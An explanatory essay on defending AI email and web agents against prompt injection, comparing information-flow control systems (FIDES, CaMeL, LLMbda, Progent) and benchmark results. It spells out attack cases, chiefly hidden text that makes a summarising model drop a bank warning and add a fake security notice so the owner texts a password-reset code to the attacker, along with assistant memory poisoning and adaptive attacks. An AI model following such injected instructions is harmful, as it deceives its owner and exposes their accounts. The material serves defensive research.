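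An owner who worries only about malicious emails from strangers doesn't need most of this. These attackers see only what reaches their own inboxes or servers. Once the model has read the mail, the agent's program has to prevent the model from affecting what is sent there, whether it is sent, or when. Any agent with web access should also run on a different computer.

An owner who worries about an internet provider or a government needs either a fixed schedule or a model that runs locally. If a local model reads the mail on a computer with no network connection, no replies cross the network and no other customer shares its cache. A separate device would fetch new mail at set times and pass it to that computer without accepting anything back. The owner needs extra hardware, loses web searches based on private mail, and must accept a weaker model. The remaining channels are physical, such as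 the heat, noise and power consumption that Chong lists. To measure them, an attacker would usually have to be near the computer or have equipment there.

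## When injected content misleads the owner

An agent on an isolated computer can still leak information through its owner, who reads its summary and then calls people, answers mail and pays bills. The attacker's email influences that summary, so the proof's fourth assumption, that the owner passes nothing on, can fail.

### The owner as a channel

Suppose the first three assumptions hold, so that A(u, s) is empty. Let h(o) be everything the attacker observes because the owner saw the output o, such as a phone call, a text message or a payment. The attacker's full view is then h(O(u, s)), and confidentiality requires that

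h(O(u, s)) = h(O(u, s')) for every u, s and s'.

A developer can meet the similar condition on the owner's display by using a viewer that never contacts the network, but nobody can do the same for h. It is constant only if no summary could ever change what the owner does where the attacker can see it, and few people want a summary they can't act on.

Suppose the owner's bank emails a six-digit code to customers who ask to reset their password. An attack could work as follows:

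1. Shortly before the morning summary, the attacker asks the bank to reset the owner's password. The bank emails the code to the owner.
2. The attacker sends another fake delivery notice. Its white text tells the model to leave the bank's email out of the summary and add a security notice instead. According to this notice, the bank has blocked a suspicious payment, and the owner must text a "case number" to a certain phone number. The case number is the code.
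3. The model obeys. The program shows the summary to the owner and sends nothing to anyone else.
4. The owner texts the case number, and the attacker uses it to reset the password.

The owner sends the text from their own phone, so Buterin's daemon never handles it and has nothing to hold for approval. Four runs show that the attacker's view depends on both the email and the secret:

| Attacker's email | Code | What the agent sends the attacker | What the owner sends the attacker |
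|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 731904 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Ordinary | 208551 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Malicious | 731904 | Nothing | 731904 |
| Malicious | 208551 | Nothing | 208551 |

A six-digit code has a million possible values, so one text message containing it leaks about 20 bits (log₂ 1,000,000). The failed-run signal described earlier leaks one bit a day, so it would take 20 days to leak as much. If a fraction p of owners send the code, the average leak is 20p bits, but this average is a poor guide to the harm. At p = 0.05 it is one bit, even though one owner in twenty loses the account and the rest lose nothing.

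An owner who never gives numbers to strangers can still leak information by making a call. The hijacked model could print one phone number in the notice if the owner's balance is above $10,000 and a different one otherwise. The attacker learns whether the balance is above $10,000 from which phone rings, even if the owner hangs up at once.

The attacker could also use the notice to ask for something the agent has never seen, such as a card PIN. The summary doesn't depend on the PIN, and the leak comes entirely from the owner's memory. To cover this case, h needs a second input for what the owner already knows. Keeping the agent away from private data doesn't prevent this leak, because the agent only passes on the false notice.

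### Harm without a leak

An attacker can also harm the owner while the confidentiality equation holds. Suppose the attacker has stolen the owner's card number and is spending money with it. The bank emails a fraud warning, but an injected instruction makes the model leave it out of the summary. The owner does nothing, whatever their secrets are, so the attacker learns nothing about those secrets. Costa and colleagues give a blunter example, in which an email contains an instruction to produce an empty summary. Such omissions are hard to spot because the owner has no false statement to check.

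A biased recommendation also needs no leak. If the owner asks for a comparison of savings accounts, hidden text on one bank's page could make the agent favour that bank. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) examines attackers who control only outside content and can't see the owner's private data. They plant a general direction, and the agent works out how to fit it to the owner. An agent that knows its owner is saving for a house could present the attacker's account as ideal for a deposit. The private data makes the pitch more convincing without leaving the agent.

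Some false reports involve no injected instruction. Kim, Choi and Lee (2025), in *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*, call this data injection. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to find a program's installation guide and follow it, and the agent finds a fake guide whose commands install malware. An owner-only agent without access to the owner's computer would not run those commands, but it might show them to the owner, who could run them. A model that ignored every planted instruction would still make this mistake, because it relied on false information in the guide.

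### Why most defences leave replies alone

Costa and colleagues built an agent called FIDES, which labels data and checks those labels against a policy. On each turn, FIDES can query its model, call a tool or finish with a reply to the user. It checks the policy only before tool calls, because Costa and colleagues treat model queries and replies to the user as "inconsequential". They add that where this assumption is not appropriate, a developer can move the check earlier to cover all three actions.

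The default makes sense for an agent that can send email and move money, since a wrong sentence does less direct damage than a wrong payment. It also keeps the agent useful. One of their policies allows a consequential action only if no untrusted data influenced it, so applying it to replies would block every summary of a stranger's email, for the same reason that full integrity was impossible earlier. But the owner-only rule removes most of the agent's other actions, so replying becomes the most consequential thing it does. The stricter check is a good fit for an owner who sends codes or pays bills based on a summary.

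This default also affects how researchers count attacks. The AgentDojo benchmark includes an injection that only tries to make the agent praise a certain destination in its reply. Costa and colleagues do not defend against it, since it neither changes which tools the agent calls nor leaks data. They excluded such cases when they reported that FIDES with policy checks stopped every attack. Their result therefore applies to actions and leaks, and does not show that the agent's summaries will be honest.

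Narisetty and colleagues find the same gap across defences that enforce rules outside the model. They note that CaMeL's designers explicitly state that preventing misleading text is not one of their goals. A program can check an email's recipient against a list, but to block a misleading summary it would have to determine whether the summary is true.

Kim and colleagues make the opposite choice in their own agent, PFI. They regard control of the final answer as a privilege that untrusted data should not have. If the answer contains untrusted data, PFI alerts the user, shows the data and its source, and asks whether to continue. By default, PFI treats everything its tools return as untrusted, so the owner in the running example would get an alert with every morning summary. Users can permanently trust a source, which stops its alerts. An owner who did this for the whole inbox would also stop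 the alert about the attacker's email.

### A demonstration and attempts in use

The false security notice in the example resembles one from a real demonstration. *Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) describes a flaw that a researcher reported to 0DIN, Mozilla's AI bug bounty programme. The researcher hid an instruction in an email using white, zero-size text. When the recipient asked Google's Gemini to summarise the email, Gemini added a warning that the recipient's Gmail password had been compromised, with a phone number to call and a reference to quote. The email had no links or attachments, and its visible text looked harmless.

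The reference number was a dummy, but a hijacked agent with access to the owner's notes could put an account number in its place, as with the "case number" above. Figueroa rated the social impact as moderate because the attack still needs a person to respond, but nobody measured how many people would. According to Android Central's *Turns out Gmail's AI email summaries aren't as secure as we thought*, Google said attackers had not used the trick.

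Companies have tried to bias assistants' recommendations in practice. Many websites now have a "Summarize with AI" button, which opens the visitor's assistant with a request already filled in. Some companies add an instruction to remember them as a trusted source. Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) found 50 different prompts of this kind in web addresses sent by email. They came from 31 real businesses in fields that included health and finance. The most aggressive prompts put whole advertisements into the assistant's memory. Microsoft traced the trend to free tools that marketers use to add such buttons.

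It is much less clear how well this worked. Microsoft reports that success varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour people had reported earlier. Its example of the danger, a finance chief who commits millions to the wrong supplier, is hypothetical. Microsoft shows that companies try to poison recommendations, but not that anyone bought anything as a result.

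Planted instructions are still rare on the web. Khodayari and Acharya (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses and found injections on 11,700 pages, or about one in 100,000. Around 70% of the instructions were in parts of the page that browsers don't display, so a person who visited the page to check the agent's answer would not see them.

### How often people notice

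Tests on agents alone can't measure how much harm misleading text does. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* cautions that successfully manipulating an assistant does not show that users act on what it tells them.

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice when an agent deceives them. They recruited 303 people online, most of them frequent users of AI, and gave each one three of nine simulated tasks, such as choosing a job candidate from a set of CVs. Every task included an attack, such as a hidden note in a CV that changed the ranking of candidates, or a corrupted travel tool that inflated a price to favour another company. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether anything had seemed unusual, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

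| Warning shown to participants | Share who noticed something wrong |
|---|---|
| One notice at the start | 8.6% |
| A reminder beside every reply | 20.0% |
| A pop-up that interrupted suspicious output | 25.0% |

The overall rate was 14.1%, and only 2.7% correctly identified the attack. Before the tasks, about three-quarters had said they were confident they could spot problems with AI, but they noticed no more than the others did. Technical experience didn't help either. With the single notice, 6.8% of technical professionals noticed something, compared with 9.6% of other participants, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

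The differences between the warnings are less certain than the low overall rate, because Li and colleagues report the group sizes inconsistently, as three groups of about 100 in one place and as 183, 60 and 60 in another. The pop-up also had an advantage it would lack in practice, since it appeared when the output was suspicious, which a real system would first have to detect. The study measured whether people noticed a problem, not whether they were harmed. Someone may notice nothing wrong and still ignore a bad recommendation, particularly in a simulation where the choice has no real consequences.

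In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) measured what people chose. Across two experiments, 2,012 frequent ebook readers each picked a book to receive from a real catalogue. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others talked to a chatbot built on one of five leading models.

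| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

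People chose sponsored books nearly three times as often with the persuasive chatbot as with the search page. The warning and labels together reduced the chatbot's rate by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. When the researchers later revealed which books were sponsored and offered a dollar instead of the book, most people who had kept their book still kept it.

The researchers gave the chatbot its instructions directly, so the study did not test injection. It shows how a model can influence a person's choice once it follows such instructions, but an attacker would first have to get it to follow them. The choice was also easy to influence. Sponsored books were no worse than the others on average, so participants lost little by taking the chatbot's advice. People would probably be more resistant to a request to text a code to a stranger, though the study didn't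 measure how much more.

### Persuading a person as well as a model

The best argument for the owner-only rule is that an attack has to fool both the model and the owner. Buterin makes a similar argument for his confirmation step. Suppose the model obeys 10% of malicious emails, and the owner then does what the attacker wants 5% of the time. If each attempt is independent, the probability of at least one leak after 20 malicious emails is 88% for an unrestricted agent and 9.5% for an owner-only agent.

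Repeated attempts to trick the owner are not really independent, but this may favour the owner. Someone who sees two strange security notices in a week may distrust the third, while a model with no memory of earlier attacks treats each one as new. People are also slower than agents. An owner might be tricked into sending a code or a document, while an unrestricted agent could send out a thousand files in a minute. Attackers can already write to the owner directly, so one could argue that restricting the agent's output reduces a new danger to ordinary phishing, which people have some practice in resisting.

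Li and colleagues argue that people are less wary of an agent's summary than of a stranger's email, whereas the last argument assumes they are equally wary. Someone who has given an agent a task mainly asks whether the task is done, not whether the result is safe, as they would with an unexpected email. A summary also removes the clues that give phishing away, such as an odd sender's address or clumsy spelling. The Gemini warning, for example, looked as if it came from Google.

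The evidence for this extra trust is indirect. Li and colleagues had no group that received the same deceptions by ordinary email, so their study can't show how much difference the agent made. The results from Salvi and colleagues suggest that the chat format matters little on its own, since people followed the neutral chatbot about as often as the search page. Persuasive text changed their choices, and an attacker can put that in an email too, although there it appears under a stranger's name.

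How well the rule works therefore depends on what the attacker wants. It helps a great deal against the theft of whole files or mailboxes, because few owners would send these to a stranger on request. It helps much less against the theft of a short code, which the owner can pass on in seconds, and hardly at all against a biased recommendation, which the attacker wants the owner to receive.

### Filters and second models

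Figueroa suggests scanning the agent's summaries for phone numbers, web addresses and urgent security language before the owner sees them. This filter would have caught the Gemini warning. But it would also flag a genuine message from the owner's dentist that includes a phone number, and it can't catch an injection that makes the agent omit a warning or recommend something in calm language.

A second model could instead compare the summary with the original emails and might notice that there is nothing about a frozen account in the visible text of the delivery notice. But it would have to read the attacker's email, which could contain instructions for the checker as well. According to Narisetty and colleagues, Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences that work on or inside the model, a group that includes such checkers. In the original evaluations, almost no attacks succeeded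 against most of these defences. Attackers who knew the defences and adapted to them succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. A detector called Attention Tracker had a perfect score on standard benchmarks, but it missed 69% of injections on another test, and all of them once the attacker inserted separator tokens.

A checker that sees only the visible text is harder to attack with white text, and would stop careless attackers. It still can't detect a lie in the visible text, because it has no independent information about the owner's bank account.

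### Fixed types of answer

An attacker can't write a false security notice if the only possible answers are "yes" and "no". FIDES can ask a quarantined model questions about untrusted text and restrict its answers to a certain type, such as yes or no, or one item from a list. Costa and colleagues use this to protect the agent's planning, because a single yes or no is unlikely to carry an injection. A developer could restrict what the owner sees in the same way. The morning summary might then show only one of eight categories for each email, such as "delivery" or "bank". The attacker could influence at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits of the summary with each email.

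Even a small influence on the agent's answer can do serious damage. If the owner asks whether the bank has sent a fraud warning, a false "no" is only one bit of information, but it could cost them thousands of dollars. An attacker's email can cause this error whenever the same model reads it together with the bank's email. A strict output format doesn't guarantee a safe answer either, because a field that accepts only phone numbers will also accept the attacker's phone number.

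The owner also loses most of a summary's usefulness, since a category can't convey what a friend's letter was about. Fixed types suit narrow questions where the owner will look further before acting on the answer.

### Confirmation through another route

The owner can also verify a request without using the agent. If a summary says the bank has frozen the account, the owner can call the number on their bank card or open the bank's app. In terms of h, the owner may still react to the false notice, but the reaction goes to the bank, so the attacker sees nothing, whatever the secrets are.

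The owner can ignore any phone number or address that arrives in a summary and use one they already have. This works even when the notice is completely convincing, because the owner doesn't have to judge whether it is true. The viewer could support this habit by hiding contact details that aren't in the owner's address book, so the owner would have to open the original email to find them.

The owner's route for checking the agent's claims has to be separate from the agent, because an attacker who has hijacked the agent can also supply a false number for the bank. A separate route doesn't help when the agent leaves out a warning, since the owner wouldn't know to ask about it. It may not help with questions such as which savings account is best either, because there may be no independent authority to ask. Neither Li and colleagues nor Salvi and colleagues tested whether people would keep to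 a rule of checking separately.

### Showing where the text came from

Checking is easier when the owner can see what a statement is based on. In the study by Li and colleagues, the pop-up helped more when the answer was easier to check. It raised the share of people who noticed something wrong from 9.8% to 50% for a web search, but only from 9.3% to 15% for a task in which the agent handled email. Li and colleagues conclude that a warning should interrupt people and also make checking quick.

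A link to the original email helps, but the owner may find nothing wrong there. In the Gemini demonstration, the instruction looked like blank space. The viewer would need to show the full text that the model received, in one readable size and colour. The surrounding program could also list every new email by sender and subject, without using the model. An injection could then remove the bank's warning from the summary but not from the list.

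Costa and colleagues suggest marking untrusted text for the user, but studies of labels give mixed results. In the book experiments, "Sponsored" labels and a warning barely changed what people chose. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that people were less persuaded when a notice before the chat disclosed that the chatbot meant to persuade them. About 500 people saw the notice, and 79% remembered it afterwards. Warnings can also backfire. In the study by Li and colleagues, some participants who missed the attack said the alerts made them trust the system more, because they took the alerts as a sign of good protection.

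The owner would also learn nothing from a general mark on the morning summary, because everything in the summary comes from email and would carry the same mark every day. The mark is useful only if it distinguishes one line from another. The agent could use a separate quarantined model for each email and have the surrounding program print the sender's address above each result. The attacker's email could then affect only its own entry, and the false notice about the bank would appear under the address of an unknown delivery company.

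Even this depends on the program correctly identifying who wrote each message. The requests behind the "Summarize with AI" buttons arrive as if the user had typed them, so an agent that trusts its user's messages would store the advertisement as the owner's own preference. Separate models also can't connect one email with another. If the owner wants to know whether Friday's delivery clashes with a friend's visit, one model has to read both messages, and either sender could have influenced the answer. Kim and colleagues handle this by labelling the model's output with the source of every untrusted item it read. An answer about two emails would list two senders, but a summary of the whole inbox might list forty, which would make the attacker's address easy to overlook.

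## How taint tracking controls an agent's outputs

An owner-only agent needs approval for every message to anyone else, but many useful tasks end with such a message. Costa and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to the user's manager. Under the owner-only rule, the agent would need approval to send the summary, even if the manager had already received all the emails.

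One way to relax the rule is to let the agent write freely to a list of approved people. But if the manager is on the list, a hijacked agent could send the manager the owner's medical letters. The manager is allowed to see some of the owner's data but not all of it, so a safe rule has to depend on both the data a message draws on and who will receive it.

Taint tracking labels inputs and passes those labels to everything computed from them while the program runs. The system then decides whether to send a message based on where its contents came from, not on how they read. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents do, justifies this approach by noting that text that looks harmless can still cause harm by influencing an agent.

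### The FIDES algorithm

FIDES, the agent that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, gives each item of data a two-part label, which records whether the item is trusted and who may read it. If one item has integrity i₁ and readers S₁, and another has i₂ and S₂, the combined label is

(i₁, S₁) ⊔ (i₂, S₂) = (i, S₁ ∩ S₂),

where i is "trusted" if i₁ and i₂ both are, and "untrusted" otherwise. The symbol ⊔, called a join, stands for Denning's least upper bound. The basic algorithm has five steps:

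1. The owner's request and the developer's instructions start with the label "trusted, readable by everyone".
2. When a tool returns a result, the program labels it with the join of the labels of the tool call, its inputs and all the data the tool read.
3. The program adds the result to the conversation. The conversation's label is the join of the labels of all its messages.
4. The model's next output gets the label of the whole conversation, because nobody can reliably tell which messages influenced it.
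5. If that output is a tool call, the program checks its labels against the tool's policy and runs the tool only if they pass.

The check doesn't use a language model, so an attacker can't get an exception through persuasion. When a call failed the check in the researchers' tests, the program reported the failure to the model, which could then try something else.

Suppose the agent finds two emails about the project. A colleague sent one to the owner and the manager, and the company trusts email from its own staff. The attacker sent the other, copied in the manager, and hid an instruction in it to forward the owner's latest email to the attacker's address. The labels develop as follows:

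| Item | Integrity | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's request | Trusted | Everyone |
| Model's call to the mail-reading tool | Trusted | Everyone |
| Colleague's email | Trusted | Owner, manager, colleague |
| Attacker's email | Untrusted | Owner, manager, attacker |
| Conversation containing both emails | Untrusted | Owner, manager |
| Model's next output | Untrusted | Owner, manager |

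The agent's next output might be a call to send the summary to the manager or to send private text to the attacker. Both calls would have the same label, so the policy must use something else to distinguish them.

### Trusted actions and permitted readers

Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies. The trusted-action policy allows a consequential tool call only if the call and all its inputs are trusted. The permitted-readers policy is the channel rule described earlier. It allows data to go out only if R ⊆ S, where R is the set of people who read the channel and S is the set of readers in the data's label.

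In the example, the trusted-action policy blocks both the summary to the manager and the message to the attacker, because the attacker's email has influenced everything the model now writes. The permitted-readers policy allows the summary and blocks only the message to the attacker, because the permitted readers are {owner, manager}.

Under the permitted-readers policy alone, an injection can still steer the agent. The attacker's email could make the agent tell the manager that the project is six months late, or send the same report forty times. The policy would allow these messages because the manager may read everything they draw on. But the attacker can't add anyone to the set of readers, so text the model writes after reading these two emails can go only to the owner and the manager. The policy limits who can receive the data itself, but not what an observer could infer from the agent's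 choice of actions, so its guarantee is weaker than noninterference. Costa and colleagues call this weaker guarantee by its established name, explicit secrecy.

The trusted-action policy alone has the opposite weakness. It lets the agent send private data to anyone until the agent reads something untrusted. Costa and colleagues accept this because they assume the owner intended any message that an attacker can't have caused.

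In their tests, the researchers combined the policies differently for different tools. An email could go out if it satisfied either policy, adding people to a calendar event had to satisfy both, and a payment required a trusted call. Any message with an untrusted link failed the permitted-readers check, because a link can leak data in its address.

The owner-only rule is the simplest case of the permitted-readers policy. If a developer labels every item {owner}, any combination of items has the same label, since {owner} ∩ {owner} = {owner}, so the program doesn't need to track labels. The condition R ⊆ {owner} holds only when the owner is the sole recipient.

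With more detailed labels, an agent's output is restricted to its owner only when the data it has read requires this. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a user, Alex, who asks an agent to handle unanswered email. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales figures, and Marco, who is not yet authorised to see them, has written to ask about them. Once the agent has read both emails, its replies have the label {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so it can't answer Marco on its own. If Priya had copied Marco in, the label would be {Alex, Marco} and the reply could go out. The same check that prevents theft by an attacker also prevents this kind of accidental leak.

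This flexibility depends on correct labels. An owner-only agent needs no information about who else may read a document, whereas FIDES will leak the document if its label includes someone who shouldn't have access.

### The dual-LLM pattern

In the basic algorithm, one untrusted email makes the rest of the conversation untrusted. A strict trusted-action policy would then stop the agent from doing much else. The usual solution is to keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions.

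Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed using two models. A privileged model takes the owner's request and can use tools, while a quarantined model reads any untrusted text. An ordinary program, the controller, passes information between them. To summarise the latest email, they would work as follows:

1. The privileged model asks the controller to fetch the email and store it under the name $VAR1.
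2. It then asks for a summary of $VAR1. The controller puts the email's text into a prompt for the quarantined model.
3. The controller stores the summary as $VAR2 and tells the privileged model only that the summary is ready.
4. The privileged model asks the controller to show $VAR2 to the owner, and the controller fills in the text.

The privileged model receives the names of the variables but never their contents, so instructions in the email can't reach it. Willison allowed one exception, for answers that the controller can verify, such as one category from a fixed list. He called his solution "pretty bad", partly because it is complicated and a single mistake that let untrusted text through would undo the protection.

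The pattern also has a gap, which researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out two years later. Willison (2025) relays their example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks an agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in a file of meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address, but if an attacker has planted text in the notes, it may return the attacker's address instead. The document then goes to the attacker, even though the privileged model's plan is what the user wanted.

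### Hidden variables in FIDES

FIDES closes this gap by giving each variable a label. It also hides less than Willison's design, because it puts part of a tool's result in a variable only if showing that part to the main model would make the conversation's label more restrictive. For example, the model might see an email's arrival time, which the mail server recorded, but see only a variable's name in place of the email's text.

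A trusted tool call can now have an untrusted input. In the manager example, the main model asks for the two emails and gets variables. It has a quarantined model write the summary, which goes into another variable, and then calls the mail-sending tool with the manager's address and that variable as the body. The labels of this final call are:

| Part of the call | Integrity | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
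| Decision to send an email | Trusted | Everyone |
| Manager's address, from the owner's contacts | Trusted | Everyone |
| Summary | Untrusted | Owner, manager |

A developer can require the decision to send an email and the recipient to be trusted, let the body be untrusted, and still check who may read the body. The summary then goes to the manager without approval. The attacker can distort the summary but can't trigger a second email or change the recipient. In Bob's case, the address came from the notes, so it would be untrusted and the call would fail.

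Some tasks need more than this. If the owner says "add any meeting requests to my calendar", the main model's next step depends on whether there are any. It can read the emails, which makes the conversation untrusted as before, or it can get one of the fixed types of answer described earlier from the quarantined model, in this case yes or no.

### CaMeL

The DeepMind researchers tried to solve this problem with CaMeL, the design with the leak through retries. Its privileged model sees only the user's request and writes the whole plan in advance, as a program in a restricted version of Python. To send Bob a reminder, the program might fetch the last email, have a quarantined model extract Bob's address, and send the reminder to that address. CaMeL's interpreter uses the labels to identify the address as coming from an email, so it can ask the user before sending anything to an unfamiliar address.

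CaMeL can also reduce what a model provider learns. Willison notes that the privileged model never receives the results of tool calls, so it can run on a provider's computers while a smaller quarantined model processes the private data on the user's own machine. However, the user has to maintain the policies, and Willison doubts that most people can do this well.

Following a plan written in advance also uses fewer tokens. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted both designs to agents that operate a computer through its screen. It reports a token overhead of 1.88× for the CaMeL version and 29.6× for the FIDES version, which resends the full history to the planning model at every step.

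### LLMbda

A label check is only as reliable as the software that passes the labels along. In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found that CaMeL's interpreter treated text as trusted even after a program had inserted untrusted values into it. Their alternative is LLMbda, the agent language discussed earlier, which has a machine-checked proof of noninterference. The proof covers the interpreter that runs the agents, so it rules out this kind of mistake.

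In LLMbda, every value has a label, and so does the conversation with the model. Sending the model a message adds the message's label to the conversation's, and the model's reply gets the combined label. Two commands let a program isolate untrusted text. "Fork" copies the conversation and discards the copy afterwards, and "clear" empties the current conversation. A program can create a quarantined model by forking the conversation, clearing the copy and asking its question there. The developer therefore chooses where to isolate text, whereas FIDES and CaMeL build the separation into their design.

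A model's reply can be code, which LLMbda runs with the conversation's label. An attacker who controls the code can't remove that label, and the theorem holds no matter what the model writes.

The theorem has to deal with random replies and with programs that never finish. Take two runs that differ only in secrets the observer may not see. Let μ(q) be the probability that the observer sees the result q in one run, and ν(q) the probability in the other. The probabilities for a run may add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is the chance that the run doesn't finish. Call the two shortfalls d and d'. The theorem states that there is a single set of probabilities ω, adding up to at most 1, with

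μ(q) ≤ ω(q) and ν(q) ≤ ω(q) for every q.

In other words, if the runs had finished more often, they could have shown the observer the same outputs with the same probabilities. Suppose an agent outputs "done" 98% of the time with one secret and 96% with another, and otherwise never finishes. This satisfies the theorem, with ω("done") = 0.98. An agent that always outputs "yes" with one secret and "no" with the other doesn't satisfy it, because ω("yes") and ω("no") would both have to be 1, which adds up to 2.

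The limit on leaks given earlier, the average chance of not finishing, follows from this. At each q, the larger of μ(q) and ν(q) is at most ω(q), so the larger values add up to at most 1. The larger of two numbers a and b is (a + b + |a − b|)/2. Adding this up over every q and rearranging gives

½ Σ |μ(q) − ν(q)| ≤ (d + d')/2.

The left side is a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. In the "done" example it is 0.01, and the limit is 0.03. If both runs always finish, the limit is 0 and the observer learns nothing. This result is as strong as the one for an owner-only agent, and it also covers agents that write to other people.

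Costa and colleagues' proof for FIDES is narrower because it covers one fixed loop and treats the model as deterministic. LLMbda still depends on the developer to label every source correctly and put a check in every tool that needs one. Garby and colleagues acknowledge that their theory treats all data sources as part of the program, so it does not yet model real outside tools.

### Results on AgentDojo

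Most tests of these systems use AgentDojo, whose 97 tasks take place in four simulated settings: an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the chat service Slack. Researchers pair each task with attacks in the same setting, and software checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it did what the attacker wanted.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with OpenAI's GPT-4o, using the most effective of AgentDojo's standard attacks. After they had removed cases that they considered harmless or that the benchmark had misjudged, the attack succeeded 152 times against a basic agent. Hidden variables alone reduced this to 21, and label checks reduced it to zero for both agents. The advantage of FIDES over the basic agent with checks is therefore in the number of tasks it can complete:

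| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic agent with label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |
| FIDES with label checks, using OpenAI's o1 | 64.5% | 68.0% | 56.2% | 54.3% |

These figures are for runs without an attack. On travel tasks, FIDES did worse than the basic agent with checks, because the policies rarely interfered and GPT-4o often misused the variables. Most of that gap disappeared with the stronger o1 model. Many banking tasks failed by design because they ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions.

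The result of zero successful attacks is less impressive than it looks because Costa and colleagues knew in advance where the attacks would be. They marked a type of data as untrusted if at least one attack in AgentDojo used it. A company labelling its own data doesn't know in advance which types attackers will use.

Garby and colleagues tested Randori, their LLMbda agent, on the banking tasks only. They combined 16 tasks with nine attacks and ran each of the 144 pairs three times on each of three models, or 1,296 runs in total. Attacks succeeded in two runs, both with GPT-5.2 on the same pair. The user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Randori had marked the file's contents as trusted in its plan, as the task required. When the researchers removed the agent's ability to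 mark the contents as trusted, the attack failed.

In 97 of the 144 pairs, the attack needed a tool that the user's task would never call, so a plan written in advance was enough to stop it. The other 47 pairs are the better test, and Randori resisted 421 of 423 attacks on them. The researchers calculate that even a perfect record on 47 pairs would not rule out a true resistance rate as low as 92.4%.

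They also ran CaMeL on the same tasks. With its label checks off, attacks succeeded in only five of 622 completed runs, so the checks had little to prevent. With the checks on, no attacks succeeded, but the share of tasks CaMeL completed with GPT-5.2 fell from 67% to 37.5%. Randori completed 75% with its checks always on. Because there were only 16 tasks, these percentages have margins of error of about 20 points or more, and Randori's lead over the unchecked CaMeL could be chance. Its lead over the checked version is larger, but Randori's plans could exempt data from the checks.

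### What a fixed set of attacks can't show

AgentDojo uses the same standard attacks against every defence. Narisetty and colleagues point out that most of the defences Nasr and colleagues broke had also looked strong against fixed attacks.

They therefore ran an adaptive test on Progent, which checks each tool call against a list of rules. Progent doesn't track where data came from, but like FIDES it makes the final decision in ordinary software. Its weak point is that a language model writes the rules and can loosen them during a task. To exploit this, the attack presented the malicious action as a routine step the user had already authorised. They ran the test three times on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, using eight tasks from each of three AgentDojo settings.

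| Condition | Mean attack success | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence, standard attack | 25.8% | 45.2% |
| Progent, standard attack | 4.2% | 27.1% |
| Progent, adaptive attack | 2.6% | 25.8% |

Progent withstood the adaptive attack, but the attack may have been weak. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the attack's milder wording made the agent less likely to obey. In the workspace setting, no attack succeeded even without a defence, so only the banking and Slack results are evidence of how well Progent works. Progent also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

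This is one of at least two published adaptive tests of a monitor of this kind, although *guardscope* (2026) calls it the only one. The other, *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), tested ten defences on five models. It used a language model to rewrite each attack over six rounds, with only the success rates of earlier versions as feedback. With GPT-4o-mini, the success rate against a filter called PIGuard rose from 0.0% for the standard attack to 28.0% for the rewritten attacks. The rewritten attacks succeeded 7.7% of the time against Progent and 52.4% with no defence.

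CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it also reduced task completion the most on four of the five models. Ma and colleagues explain that designs that track information are hard to beat by rewording an email, because rewording doesn't change the email's label. An attacker would do better to get a false label onto the data, persuade the user to approve a message, or use a side channel. Narisetty and colleagues recommend testing all three attacks, but neither adaptive study did so.

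Fixed attacks are also becoming too weak to test defences. Ma and colleagues found that the standard attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, so any defence on that model would look nearly perfect. *AgentDyn* (2026), a newer benchmark with more open-ended tasks, acknowledges that its own attacks are relatively weak against the latest models.

A model that resists old attacks may still be vulnerable to new ones. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that AgentDojo's standard attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time on GPT-5.2 without added defences. Attacks that passed off the attacker's text as trusted data, such as a sender's name, succeeded 49.1% of the time. CaMeL's strictest setting stopped all of these attacks, while every other defence tested let through at least 22.2%.

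### Early use in Microsoft's products

Taint tracking for agents has begun to move from research into products. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that FIDES was available in Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. Microsoft lists it as experimental. GitHub's command-line coding agent, Copilot CLI, also has an experimental version that developers can switch on.

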